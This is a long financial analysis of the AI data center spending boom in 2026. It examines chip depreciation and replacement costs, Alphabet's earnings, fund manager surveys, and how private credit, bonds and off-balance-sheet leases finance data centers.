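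The other reason is that a chip can work profitably for six years and still lose most of its value in three. Suppose a cluster of servers costs $60 million and earns $30 million in its first year after running costs, and that its earnings then fall by a third every year. Over six years it earns $82 million, so it was worth buying. By the end of year three it has earned 77% of that total, but a company that spreads the cost evenly over six years has expensed only half of it. The company therefore overstates its profits in the early years and understates them later. If rents generally fall like this, the companies are right that chips last six years, and Burry is right that early profits are overstated. Rents have risen in 2026, which is evidence against such a steep decline, at least so far.

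### Analysts disagree about the size of the bill

The consensus is that depreciation will rise steeply. AdvisorAnalyst's *The AI Capex Boom's Hidden Tax on S&P 500 Profitability* cites estimates that depreciation and amortization will rise from 7% of the hyperscalers' revenue in 2022 to 12% by 2027. LPL's *Imagining the Unthinkable for AI Investors* uses a forecast that the four largest hyperscalers will spend more than $4 trillion on capex from 2025 through 2030. If half of that is for AI and loses 20% of its value each year, depreciation on the AI assets alone would be about $400 billion a year, which the companies would have to deduct from profit whether or not the revenue materialized.

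Analysts' depreciation forecasts for individual companies vary widely. For Meta's depreciation and amortization in 2028, the standard deviation of analysts' estimates, a measure of how far they typically are from the average, is 24% of the average, 卜 reports. For Meta's revenue in the same year, it is 4%.

The hyperscalers' depreciation is hard to forecast. Until recently they owned few physical assets for their size, so their past figures are a poor guide. They disclose little about which expense lines contain the depreciation, they can change useful lives, and much data center construction is financed off the balance sheet. Many analysts also don't model AI equipment separately. David Zion, founder of the accounting research firm Zion Research Group, thinks the consensus forecast may be systematically too low.

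This uncertainty is the best support for Roberts's warning, whether or not Burry is right. The S&P 500 was trading at about 22 times its expected earnings for the next 12 months, above its historical average. At that multiple, an error of a few billion dollars in depreciation can move a company's market value by many times as much, even though no cash has changed hands.

There are also signs that revenue can keep up. According to a column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), Microsoft's bookings of future AI sales matched its expected depreciation, and the company had been careful not to buy too many chips of any one generation.

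### Depreciation is non-cash, but replacing chips is not

Roberts countered his own warning by noting that depreciation is a non-cash charge, which lowers reported earnings but not operating cash flow. He wrote that a collapse in free cash flow mostly reflects high capital spending, and that investors should not take it as proof of a failing business. His main example was Amazon, whose twelve-month free cash flow had dropped from $25.9 billion to $1.2 billion while it carried out a capex plan of roughly $200 billion.

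This is correct as accounting. The cash column in the table above is the same whichever useful life the company picks. "Bill" is therefore an odd word for Roberts's title, since the companies have already paid for the chips and will only report the cost later.

The reply fails if the chips have to be replaced sooner. In year 6, the same company owns servers that cost $360 billion. To keep the fleet at that size, it must replace a sixth of it each year, for $60 billion, if the servers last six years, or a third, for $120 billion, if they last three. The extra $60 billion a year is cash, and the company needs to spend it even if its accounts assume a six-year life. If it kept spending only $60 billion a year, its fleet would eventually shrink to half the size.

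Because $60 billion of new chips can do much more work than $60 billion of old ones, a company that only wanted to keep its computing power constant could spend less on each replacement. But the hyperscalers are competing to offer the newest models at the lowest cost, so constant computing power is unlikely to be enough.

Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* estimates how much of the hyperscalers' capex adds to their assets rather than offsetting wear and obsolescence. If AI hardware lasts two years, less than 20% of each year's spending is a real addition, or under $130 billion of the $650 billion forecast for 2026. If it lasts seven years, the share is still below 60%, or under $390 billion. Steel mills and railroad tracks, the usual comparisons, lasted 40 to 45 years, Brightman of Research Affiliates wrote in an article covered by Fortune (2026).

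These shares are probably too pessimistic. The calculation applies a single useful life to all capital spending, including buildings, but only about half of Microsoft's spending in the third quarter of 2025 went on short-lived items such as chips, according to the Advisor Perspectives column. It also counts chips' loss of value as replacement, even while the chips are still running and, in 2026, still earning good rents.

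The cash cost of short chip lives would therefore come mostly after 2026. If chips last three years, the hyperscalers will have to replace their 2025 purchases in 2028 and their 2026 purchases in 2029. If half of all capex goes on such equipment, as it did at Microsoft, the replacements would cost about $206 billion in 2028 and $380 billion in 2029 at the original prices. Analysts expect the five companies' combined free cash flow to recover from only about $16 billion in 2026 to $185 billion in 2028 and $387 billion in 2029. Those forecasts must already allow for some replacement, so subtracting the full cost would count part of it twice. But the amounts are similar, and the recovery could largely disappear if the chips need replacing on Burry's schedule.

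The forecast recovery also assumes that growth in capex will slow after 2027. Roberts was skeptical of this in his companion piece because companies like Alphabet kept raising their budgets. The column in Advisor Perspectives suggests that a wide gap between profit and cash flow is normal early in a building program, but that if the gap persists, replacement costs may be starting to contribute to it. In July 2026 the gap was wide and the program was still accelerating, so it was too early to tell whether replacement costs were contributing.

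### Roberts recommended buying

Despite its ominous title, Roberts's article ends by recommending the shares. He thought the market was "pricing the bill and ignoring the asset", and pointed to the growth and backlogs of Google Cloud and its two main rivals. Microsoft had a backlog of more than $600 billion, and its cloud business, Azure, was growing at close to 40%. Amazon had a backlog of more than $360 billion, and growth at its cloud business, AWS, had sped up to 28%. Roberts would use the weakness in the shares to build positions "in pieces rather than all at once" in companies whose cloud growth and backlog clearly justified the spending.

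He was going slowly because valuations were high, capex guidance kept rising, and the S&P 500 had just fallen below its 50-day average, which many traders read as a warning. He said further falls over the next quarter or two would not surprise him. His firm didn't own Meta because Meta has no cloud division to sell its computing power through and must earn back its spending through its own products, mainly advertising.

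The companion piece, published a day or so earlier, ended more defensively. An automated summary on thenote.app lists its advice as trimming the positions that had risen most, hedging, and keeping cash in case of disappointments. An investor could follow both articles by selling some winners and buying back slowly at lower prices. Someone who read only the companion piece would end up considerably more bearish than Roberts was.

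Roberts told readers to wait for the following week, when he wrote that four of the five biggest spenders would report. Only three of the five were due that week. Microsoft and Meta were scheduled for 29 July and Amazon for 30 July, according to the calendar in *Market Update 7/22/26* (Ablin, 2026). Alphabet had already reported, and Oracle reports on a different schedule. Roberts's fourth company was Apple, which he described as barely part of the story.

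## How Alphabet, analysts and other investors answered

Alphabet's revenue was 2.2% above analysts' average forecast, according to Kataria's *Alphabet postQ* (2026), so weak sales did not cause the fall in its shares. The shares dropped about 4% in after-hours trading on 22 July, and the loss had nearly doubled by the next day's close. Rachel Winter, a partner at the wealth manager Killik & Co, took the after-hours drop as a sign of "a little bit of concern" about the level of spending, according to The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026).

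### Pichai and Ashkenazi defend the spending

Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, raised the bears' concern on the July call when he asked how Alphabet's view of the size and timing of the return on its AI investment had changed in a year. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, replied that AI was in "very early innings", according to the transcript in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. He said that most of what the newest models could do had yet to reach consumers as products, and that the companies he spoke to had barely started using them. He saw "extraordinary opportunities with extraordinary returns" and said Alphabet had, if anything, become more bullish, but he didn't give a rate of return or say when the returns would come.

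Ashkenazi, the finance chief, said Alphabet would keep investing as long as it saw an attractive return. She said it had greatly increased its capacity over three years and "the demand still outpaces that investment". Her rule is sensible, but outsiders cannot check whether Alphabet is following it, because she did not give the return the company expects or the minimum it would accept.

The executives had better evidence about demand. Existing cloud customers were using over 50% more than they had committed to buy, and Google was winning new ones at more than twice the previous year's rate. Developers and businesses were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute with Google's models, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. These figures are evidence against Dowd's claim that businesses were cutting back, at least among Google's customers.

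However, some of the demand that exceeds Alphabet's capacity comes from Alphabet itself. Pichai said the company first allocates the computing power it needs to keep developing the most advanced models, then supplies products such as Search, YouTube and Cloud. No customer pays directly for that model development. A bear could accept that Alphabet is short of computing power and still doubt that the extra capacity will pay for itself.

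Alphabet was also renting capacity from other companies, and planned to rent more in the third quarter while it built its own. Ashkenazi warned that this would slightly reduce Cloud's profit margin. Pichai argued that an expensive six-month rental was worth it if it secured a large customer for several profitable years. Alphabet would not rent servers if its own were idle, so the shortage was real in July.

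Ashkenazi's comments partly supported the bears on two points. She said depreciation and energy costs would keep weighing on profits, which is the core of Roberts's July argument. She also said Alphabet turns first to cash from operations, then to debt, then to new shares. It had no plans for another share sale, apart from a gradual program connected with taxes on employees' stock awards. Alphabet would therefore have to cover any further shortfall from its savings or by borrowing.

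### Morningstar keeps its valuation

The research firm Morningstar left its estimate of Alphabet's fair value at $433 a share and rated the stock four stars out of five, meaning it considered the shares cheap. In *Alphabet Earnings*, its analysts expected free cash flow to stay negative for several quarters. They told investors to concentrate on the returns from AI, citing the growth in Search and a cloud backlog nearly five times as large as a year earlier. They also expected growth to speed up in 2027 as hardware sales increased.

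These positions are consistent. A fair value estimate depends on the cash a company will produce over many years, so a few negative quarters change it little if the equipment earns enough afterward. But the backlog and the growth in Search measure sales, and a return also depends on profit and the amount invested.

Alphabet's published figures allow a rough estimate of the return on its capex. Its operating income in the second quarter was about $9.4 billion higher than a year earlier, or $38 billion at an annual rate, and its capex over the four quarters to June was $132.5 billion. If the new equipment produced all of the extra profit, it was earning 28% a year before tax. That figure leaves out some of the equipment's depreciation. About 60% of the second quarter's infrastructure spending went on servers, and if that share held all year, a full year's depreciation on them over six years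 would be about $13 billion. Some of that had already been deducted from operating income, but subtracting all of it leaves a return of 19%.

That is a healthy return, and it supports Morningstar's view. The estimate is generous in one respect, because Search would have grown somewhat without the new servers, but it is also held down by equipment that was not yet running. It uses the whole company's profit because Cloud's profit leaves out much of the cost of developing AI models. Alphabet records its shared AI research in a separate category, which lost $5.8 billion in the quarter. The estimate does not show what the even larger spending due in the second half of 2026 would earn.

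### Little direct response to the July articles

Alphabet and Morningstar were responding to the stock market rather than to Dowd. No major news outlet or named analyst appears to have replied directly to his essay. Apart from ZeroHedge's republication, the main trace of it elsewhere is thenote.app's *'Caution Is Warranted'*, an automated summary of the ZeroHedge version. Szafron's interview was the closest Dowd came to being cross-examined.

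Readers who commented on Substack did not examine the argument either. One replied to Dowd's warning about blackouts by describing a four-day power cut over the Independence Day holiday, and another wrote about American know-how passing to China. Roberts's July article also seems to have drawn no prominent reply.

The lack of replies reflects Dowd's standing more than his argument, because large outlets were soon reporting similar worries from other people. In September, CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* covered Wall Street analysts who thought the AI rally was ending. In October, Ma's *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'* (2026) in Fortune reported that Wall Street was split over whether the latest warnings were another false alarm.

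Two weeks later, Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, reported a Wall Street veteran's view that constraints on AI were "healthy for the durability of the AI boom", because slower growth lets some of the excess out early and so makes the boom last longer. The veteran was not addressing Dowd, but this is close to a reply to his view that slower growth is a sign that the end is near.

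### Roberts divides the bear case into three claims

Roberts, who had supplied part of the bears' case in July, published the most detailed reply to them in August. In *AI Bear Case*, carried by Advisor Perspectives, he complained that skeptics blur three claims into "a single mood": the earnings are fake, the demand is manufactured, and the spending will never earn a return. He partly accepted the first two and rejected the third.

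On earnings, Roberts agreed that Burry had a fair point about depreciation. But he repeated his July defense that depreciation is a non-cash charge. That defense overlooks the cost of replacing chips that wear out early. Roberts came close to admitting this later in the article, when he wrote that Amazon and Microsoft had years to earn a return on their earlier investments in cloud computing, whereas a chip with a life of two or three years "has to pay off fast".

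The second claim concerns circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer who then buys its products. Roberts called the concern legitimate but limited. He cited an estimate by the bank UBS that Nvidia's arrangement with OpenAI could account for up to 13% of Nvidia's projected 2026 revenue, and concluded that the other 87% came from customers buying at arm's length. That conclusion does not follow, because the UBS figure covers only one arrangement, and Roberts wrote that analysts had counted more than $800 billion of such deals across the industry.

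Roberts was firmest about the third claim, concluding that "Nobody is paying for this" was no longer a serious position. Skeptics often cite an MIT study in which 95% of companies' AI pilot projects had no measurable effect on profit. Roberts answered that the study measured what buyers gained rather than what sellers earned. He cited a Morningstar estimate that American AI companies took in about $100 billion for their services in 2025, enough to cover the cost of running the models.

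Roberts's evidence shows that AI has revenue, but that doesn't refute the claim he set out to reject, because a company can have many paying customers and still never recover what it spent. By his own figures, the four largest hyperscalers alone spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025, and he called it "a live question" whether revenue would ever cover training and research as well. Near the end he wrote that spending was running years ahead of payback and that the return was not yet proven.

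Roberts said his real worry was free cash flow, but his figure for Alphabet was out of date. He cited a forecast from a 6 February article, before Alphabet raised its guidance in July, that its free cash flow would fall from $73 billion in 2025 to roughly $8 billion in 2026. Free cash flow for the first half of 2026 was $4.2 billion. To reach $8 billion for the year under the new guidance, Alphabet would need $118–128 billion of operating cash flow in the second half, compared with $101 billion in the second half of 2025.

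### Why the rejection of the third claim misses Dowd

Dowd wrote in July that he objected to share prices that left no room for disappointment, and that skepticism "isn't denial of eventual AI value". He never claimed that AI would earn nothing, so rejecting the third claim does not answer him. Roberts largely agreed with him about price. He cited Cisco, which made network equipment during the dot-com boom. It had real revenue in 2000, but its shares fell 80% and took most of two decades to recover. Neither of Roberts's later articles mentions Dowd.

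One part of Dowd's essay does concern revenue. He claimed that businesses were restricting their use of AI because of the cost. A total for 2025 cannot show whether customers were pulling back in mid-2026. Alphabet's second-quarter figures are better evidence, as are some that Roberts gave in September. He wrote that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from about $9 billion to a reported $47 billion in a year, and that Microsoft's AI business had passed $37 billion. These figures suggest that customers were not pulling back in general, but they do not show whether investors were paying too much for the growth.

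The remaining disagreement is about whether investors should own the shares in the meantime.

### Excess and the trade

In September, Roberts argued in *AI Bears*, on Real Investment Advice, that the bears could be right about the excess and still be wrong about the trade. He conceded that the ten largest companies made up about 43% of the S&P 500, against a peak of 27% in the dot-com boom, and that large depreciation charges would arrive between 2027 and 2029 whether or not the revenue did. But he said that the bears had "no timing" and that the companies were paying for most of the construction themselves.

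An investor who sold when Dowd began warning about stocks in 2025 missed a further gain of 17%. Stocks would have to fall about 15% for that investor to catch up with one who held on, ignoring dividends and the income on whatever the seller held instead. The S&P 500 gained nearly 120% in a four-year bull market, according to 金融界's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026). Anyone who sold early enough to miss all of that gain would need a fall of almost 55% to catch up, which is more than Dowd's own forecast of 40–50%. His first recession forecasts were for 2023, near the beginning of that rise.

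Roberts's alternative was to own AI shares in an amount that would make a 50% fall "uncomfortable rather than fatal". In August he had compared a position of 4% of a portfolio with one of 9%. If the shares halve, the first investor loses 2% of the portfolio and the second 4.5%. He also advised:

- preferring companies that pay for their own construction to those that borrow
- spreading the money across chips, cloud computing and power
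- buying only where existing earnings support the price
- keeping cash for a correction

This is sound advice for someone who picks shares, but Roberts pointed out that index funds make it harder to follow. If shares in the ten largest companies fell by half and all others held steady, an S&P 500 fund would lose more than 21%. The fund's owner already has a far larger position than Roberts recommends, although the ten companies depend on AI to different degrees.

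Roberts's historical evidence is weaker. He wrote that Nvidia has fallen by at least 55% five times since 2000 and recovered each time, so investors with modest positions could wait out a fall. But a share that falls 55% must then rise 122% to regain its earlier price, and Roberts chose Nvidia after it had become one of the most successful companies in history. An investor in 2000 could just as easily have held Cisco, whose shares took more than two decades to regain that year's peak.

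Roberts ended with Fred Hickey, the bear he said he most admired, who has written the newsletter *The High-Tech Strategist* since 1987. Hickey thinks the data center boom is worse than the overbuilding of fiber-optic networks that ended in 2000. Roberts reports that Hickey has traded all five of Nvidia's collapses correctly and expects a sixth, yet has only about 1% of his portfolio in puts, which are options that gain value when a share falls. Roberts inferred that even Hickey treats the bet as a hedge, and recommended the same approach.

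Hickey could gain much more than the 1% of his portfolio he has in puts. Suppose a share trades at $100 and a put giving the right to sell it at $80 costs $2. If the share falls to $40, the put is worth $40, or 20 times its cost, and a 1% stake becomes 20% of the original portfolio. If the share stays above $80 until the option expires, the holder loses only the 1%. A position like this suits someone who is confident of a crash but unsure when it will come. If Hickey owns no technology shares in the other 99% of his portfolio, he is much more bearish than the puts alone suggest.

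### What fund managers thought

Roberts also reasoned that if most investors already expected a crash, it might not come when they expected. He wrote in September 2026 that 54% of professional managers in a Bank of America survey were calling AI a bubble, and that they had ranked the Magnificent Seven as the most crowded trade for nearly two years.

The 54% figure was almost a year old. It matches the record reading from the October 2025 survey, which Wallstreetcn's *Bank of America fund manager survey* (2025) reported on 15 October. Quartz described the same 54% as managers who thought technology stocks were overvalued, which is a milder opinion. The claim about the most crowded trade was also out of date. 金融界 reported that in July 2026 a record 80% of managers named semiconductor shares as the most crowded trade.

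Bank of America also asks managers each month to name the biggest tail risk, an unlikely event that would do great damage. The share choosing an AI bubble has risen and fallen sharply. The figures below come from investingLive's *BofA FMS* (2025) for November 2025, Dew (2026) for April to June, and Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026) for the last two months.

| Survey | Managers naming an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk |
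|---|---|
| November 2025 | 45% |
| April 2026 | 5% |
| May 2026 | 11% |
| June 2026 | 28% |
| October 2026 | 23% |
| November 2026 | 34% |

When Roberts wrote in September, the managers' main fear was a disorderly rise in bond yields. They were also heavily invested, with only 3.5% of their assets in cash in August. That month, Bank of America's indicator of investor mood reached a level the bank treats as a signal to sell. With current figures, Roberts's contrarian argument would have led to the opposite conclusion, since most professionals were still betting on the boom.

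Dowd's view differed from the managers' in July. In the June survey, 56% of managers said AI stocks were in a "boom" and another 21% chose "euphoria", the stage at which prices become dangerous. By early October, 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% disagreed. Even then, managers were buying technology stocks, and the share holding more of them than their benchmark exceeded the share holding fewer by 37 percentage points, the widest gap since August 2020.

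In November, fund managers' tech overweight shrank to 12 points, the largest monthly drop since 2006, according to HedgeCo's *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Only 16% of managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. Investors had also objected in November 2025, when they said for the first time in two decades that companies were overinvesting, Fortune (2025) reported. The companies then raised their budgets.

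The November survey also found that 52% of managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capex within six months. This is nearer to Dowd's forecast than anything in the summer surveys, but a cut by any one company would be enough. If each of five companies had an independent 13% chance of announcing a cut, the chance of at least one cut would be about 50%. The managers also did not share Dowd's view of the economy, since just 3% predicted a recession.

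Dowd had expected trouble in the credit markets to begin in private credit. Among the managers, 30% agreed with him, but 38% chose the hyperscalers' bonds.

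## Whether lenders will keep financing data centers

Private credit funds and buyers of the hyperscalers' bonds both finance data centers, but different builders depend on each, and one kind of lending can shrink while the other grows.

### Who pays for a data center

A hyperscaler pays for data centers first from its operating cash flow. If that falls short, it can sell bonds or new shares. It can also have another company raise the money, build the data center and lease it to the hyperscaler.

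In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture for Hyperion, its large data center in Louisiana, with Blue Owl Capital, a manager of private credit funds. The venture's financing company, Beignet Investor, raised $30 billion, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. Private credit funds lent $27 billion of it and Blue Owl put in $3 billion as an owner.

Bonds have been the hyperscalers' main source of outside money, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. But in a podcast recorded on 3 August, Goldman Sachs (2026) said the hyperscalers had issued only about 40% of the nearly $500 billion of AI-related debt sold so far that year.

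| Builder | Main sources of money | What could cut them off |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Operating cash, then bonds; Alphabet has also sold shares | Bond investors reaching their limits on one company or industry |
| Oracle | Operating cash, bonds, leases, loans to separate projects | A downgrade to junk status |
| Developers and separate financing companies | Private credit, bank loans, bonds repaid from rent | Lack of a tenant that lenders trust |
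| Smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave | Riskier bonds and loans | Higher interest rates, or doubts about their customers |

### Withdrawals from private credit funds

Dowd's July essay called private credit "effectively paused". He was right about the withdrawals. In the second quarter, investors in Blackstone's $79 billion private credit fund asked to cash in 10% of its shares, and the fund allowed only 5% (Kilgour, 2026, *Private credit is making big promises but can it keep them?*). Such funds let investors ask for their money back every quarter, but the companies they lend to take years to repay, and the loans are hard to sell in the meantime.

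Itay Goldstein and Yao Zeng of the Wharton School studied 52 such funds. In the second quarter of 2026, for the first time, the funds paid departing investors more than they took in from new ones. They also held back $10.7 billion of withdrawal requests, according to a summary in The Culled Criterion's *Semi-Liquid Private Credit Hits the Redemption Wall*. The researchers' own account, Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds Are in Fragile Territory* (2026), warned of "run-like conditions".

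Withdrawal requests may overstate how much money investors want to take out. An investor who expects to receive only half of what they request has a reason to ask for twice as much, as chip buyers do in a shortage. But a fund that restricts withdrawals will struggle to attract new investors, and without new money it can make few new loans.

These funds are a small part of the industry. The $10.7 billion is about 0.6% of the $1.9 trillion in American private credit in 2025, according to a Federal Reserve report cited by Kilgour. Other funds take money from pension funds and insurers that agree not to withdraw it for years, so these other funds cannot suffer the same kind of run. FundOpsHQ's *Largest private credit fund closes of 2026* (2026) lists 69 private credit funds that finished raising money between March and early December, including only those the site had covered. Investors probably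 promised some of that money before the trouble began, but so many funds would not have finished raising money if the industry had paused.

Data centers also may not have depended heavily on the funds under pressure. Amanda Lynam, head of credit strategy research at Goldman Sachs, said that private infrastructure and real estate funds had been doing much of this lending. She estimated that these funds, together with private equity and private credit funds, had $4.5 trillion worldwide that they had raised but not yet invested. According to the BIS's annual report, the direct lending funds that dominate private credit had about 15% of their portfolios in AI and information technology, a category that includes ordinary software companies.

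Dowd's "effectively paused" therefore describes only one part of the industry, and only for a few months. The pressure began to ease even there. Withdrawal requests at Blue Owl's largest fund of this type fell again in the third quarter, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, although some other funds were still under stress.

### Where the 50% came from

Dowd cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that private credit could supply up to half of the outside money. That estimate dates from July 2025, a year before his essay. Morgan Stanley expected companies to spend $2.9 trillion on data centers through 2028, The Edge Singapore reported. Big technology companies could pay for about half from their own cash, and private credit could supply $800 billion of the remaining $1.5 trillion.

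That is 53% of the outside money but only 28% of all the spending. The figure was also a forecast of how much private lenders could lend, not a measure of what they had already lent.

Morgan Stanley greatly underestimated how much the bond market would lend. It expected corporate debt to supply $200 billion through 2028, according to World Finance. The hyperscalers alone issued $108 billion of debt in 2025 and another $194 billion by early August 2026, exceeding the forecast by about 50% with more than two years to go. Some of those bonds predate the forecast, and some of the money will go to other uses. Even so, bond investors had become much more important than Dowd's figure implies, so a retreat by private credit would do less damage.

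### What Goldman's credit desk saw

Dowd also wrote that lenders were "reassessing their exposure", which he said Goldman Sachs's credit desk had "recently highlighted". He did not name a document, but Zach Ablon, who runs the credit sales desk, said much the same in the August podcast. Ablon's evidence was more about the hyperscalers' bonds than private credit.

Early in the year, a large AI-related bond sale would attract about 15 insurers ordering at least $50 million each of the 30-year bonds. By the end of the second quarter there were about half as many. Over 12 months, the spread on a group of leading AI companies' debt had nearly doubled from 0.74 percentage points. (A spread is the extra yield that investors demand over government bonds.)

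Demand for hyperscalers' bonds had also weakened by July. Meta's $30 billion bond sale in October 2025 drew $125 billion of orders, according to IESE Insight. Ma (2026) reported in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* that investors ordered nearly $5 of hyperscaler bonds for each dollar on sale in February 2026, but less than $2 in July. Orders for all investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, fell by only about 50 cents per dollar on sale. Amazon had to pay roughly 0.2 percentage points extra on the longest bonds in a $25 billion sale in July.

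The extra interest is small, at $2 million a year for each $1 billion borrowed. Amazon also sold all the bonds. Orders of less than $2 for each $1 of bonds offered are weak for a hyperscaler, but a sale fails only when orders fall below $1.

Ablon attributed the weaker demand to many investors' limits on how much they will lend to any one company, which have little to do with doubts about AI. An insurer that has reached its limit on Amazon must stop buying its bonds, even if the insurer is certain that Amazon will repay. AI-related companies issued 1% of new investment-grade bonds in 2024, 7% in 2025 and about 18% in 2026.

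Lynam said repeatedly in the same podcast that Goldman was "not concerned about access to capital". By her estimate, the hyperscalers could borrow another $2 trillion and keep their investment-grade ratings. The American investment-grade market is a tighter limit. It could absorb about $510 billion more, or about two years of borrowing at the 2026 rate, if each hyperscaler became as large a borrower as the biggest banks. After that, she expected foreign bond buyers and private funds to fill the gap. Goldman earns fees from arranging such borrowing, which gives it a reason to predict more, but the limits Lynam and Ablon described are specific enough to take seriously.

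Some bears thought lenders were too generous. In August, researchers at Andromeda Capital Management complained that spreads on AI debt were so low that investors had "almost no upside and plenty of downside", Morningstar reported. The researchers shared Dowd's doubts about AI returns, but low spreads are a sign that lenders are eager to lend.

Ablon also differed from Dowd about what a slowdown would do. He was watching the "double derivative" of capex, his term for Dowd's second derivative. If spending grew more slowly, he could imagine hyperscalers' bonds rising in price because the companies would need to borrow less. A slowdown could therefore benefit the hyperscalers' existing lenders even if it hurt chipmakers' shareholders.

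### The words Dowd attributed to the BIS

Dowd's essay attributes a quotation to the BIS that ends with "the risk of overinvestment boom-bust cycles we've seen before". The quotation is not in the discussion of AI in *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of the BIS's annual report. The chapter makes the same points about jobs, bottlenecks and overinvestment, so Dowd presented a fair paraphrase as a quotation.

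The actual text would have supported his argument better. It warns that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing" and turn the boom into a long investment bust. It compares AI with canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com boom. In each case, a real technological advance attracted more money than its commercial returns could justify, and a recession followed.

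But in the BIS's account, AI earns less than investors hoped and lenders then withdraw, whereas Dowd expected lenders to move first. If the BIS is right, lending mainly spreads a problem that starts with weak demand, and it should hold up as long as revenue does. The BIS also described this withdrawal as a risk, not as something already happening. Its bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, published in January 2026, called the risks to financial stability "moderate".

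### How a lease stays off the balance sheet

Suppose a developer sets up a company to build a $10 billion data center. The company borrows $9 billion and its owners put in $1 billion. In 2026 a hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year, starting when the building is ready in 2028.

The hyperscaler has promised to pay $15 billion, but it records no debt in 2026. It discloses the promise only in a note to its accounts, alongside other leases that have not begun. In 2028 it adds the lease to its balance sheet at the present value of the 15 payments, which is $10.4 billion at an interest rate of 5%. If the hyperscaler records the rent as a running cost, the $10 billion construction cost never appears in its capex.

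If the developer's company pays 6% interest and repays its loan in equal annual payments over the 15 years, it owes its lenders $927 million a year. The rent covers that and leaves $73 million a year for the owners, who also keep the building. A hyperscaler that borrowed $10 billion itself at 5% would pay $963 million a year, $37 million less than the rent, and would own the building at the end. A hyperscaler that rents pays the extra to avoid borrowing the money itself and to leave the construction to someone else.

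The lenders are relying more on the hyperscaler's promise to pay rent than on the developer. That promise may be weaker than it looks because such leases contain exit clauses, according to the BIS's annual report. If the hyperscaler in the example left after five years, it would have paid $5 billion in rent and the lenders would still be owed $6.8 billion. They would have to find another tenant, probably when other data centers were also losing theirs.

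### Why the totals run from $1.2 trillion to $3 trillion

Several organizations added up these obligations in 2026 and published very different totals, four of which are in the table. Moody's figure comes from *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026), and Nikkei's comes from *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (Yamada, 2026). 9fin, a debt-market news service, made its own count. Morgan Stanley's figure comes from *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026).

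| Count | Total | Companies | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, July | $1.2 trillion | Hyperscalers | Off-balance-sheet deals that Moody's considers equivalent to debt, over $820 billion of it for data centers under construction |
| Nikkei, July | $1.65 trillion | The five hyperscalers | Leases not yet begun, and chips and servers on order; partly estimated |
| 9fin | $2.7 trillion | A wider group including Nvidia and SpaceX | Leases not yet begun, and firm purchase and supply commitments |
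| Morgan Stanley, August | About $3 trillion | The five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom | $1.1 trillion of leases not yet begun and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments |

In September, Roberts credited the $1.65 trillion to the BIS, but the figure is Nikkei's own and does not appear in the BIS chapter on AI. ZeroHedge's June total of $1.8 trillion also falls within the range. The $3 trillion that The Wall Street Journal reported in August matches Morgan Stanley's count.

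The larger totals include more companies and are also more recent. Nikkei finished its count before Alphabet and three of the other hyperscalers had published their second-quarter results. Morgan Stanley put Alphabet's purchase commitments in those results at $707 billion, compared with $72.5 billion in 2025, so Alphabet alone could explain much of the difference between the totals. Microsoft's commitments for leases that had not yet begun also rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one fiscal year, according to 9fin.

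Moody's has the best measure for anyone worried about debt. A lease is like a loan, because the tenant must pay whether or not it can use the building profitably. A chip order, by contrast, is a promise to buy something the company wants and other companies would gladly take over in a shortage. Axios points out that companies could renegotiate their commitments, and a supplier would have good reason to agree if its largest customer were in trouble.

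Adding these totals to developers' debts would also be a mistake. In the example above, the developer's $9 billion loan and the hyperscaler's $15 billion of rent pay for the same data center, and the developer repays the loan from that rent.

### The comparison with the telecom bust

In *AI Bears*, on Real Investment Advice, Roberts answered worries about debt mainly by arguing that the borrowers had changed. In the late 1990s, he wrote, companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing borrowed to lay fiber-optic cable, and the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent money to customers that could not pay it back. When revenue came late, the borrowers went bankrupt. Roberts wrote that four of the most profitable companies ever were now paying for about two-thirds of 2026 capex from operating cash flow and equity.

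He was right that the four companies were financially strong. *Carnage In Hyperscaler Credit* (2026), an article on his firm's site, Real Investment Advice, gives their debt as 0.18 to 0.51 times shareholders' equity, compared with about 0.8 for the average S&P 500 company. All four had high credit ratings, and since the start of 2025 their spreads had stayed at or below those of similarly rated companies.

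The phrase "cash flow and equity" is less reassuring, because it combines a company's own money with money from new shareholders. Alphabet's operating cash flow would have covered 87% of its second-quarter capex, but the company also raised about $70 billion from investors, mostly by selling shares. Alphabet does not have to repay shareholders, so their money cannot bankrupt it the way debt bankrupted WorldCom. Roberts's grouping is therefore reasonable for judging the risk of default, but it overstates how much of the boom the companies were funding themselves.

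Debt's share of capex is rising slowly, but the amount borrowed is rising fast. The percentages below come from Goldman Sachs, and the 2027 amount is its percentage multiplied by Bank of America's capex forecast of $1.2 trillion.

| Year | Debt's share of hyperscaler capex | New debt |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | $108 billion |
| 2026, forecast | About 33% | About $250 billion |
| 2027, forecast | 35% | About $420 billion |

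Goldman also expected about $300 billion of data center and project financing in 2027, on top of the hyperscalers' own borrowing. If all of it is debt and pays for buildings that do not count toward the hyperscalers' capex, lenders would supply $720 billion of the $1.5 trillion total, or nearly half. This rough estimate combines different forecasts, but it suggests that Roberts's two-thirds figure describes the four richest companies better than the whole boom.

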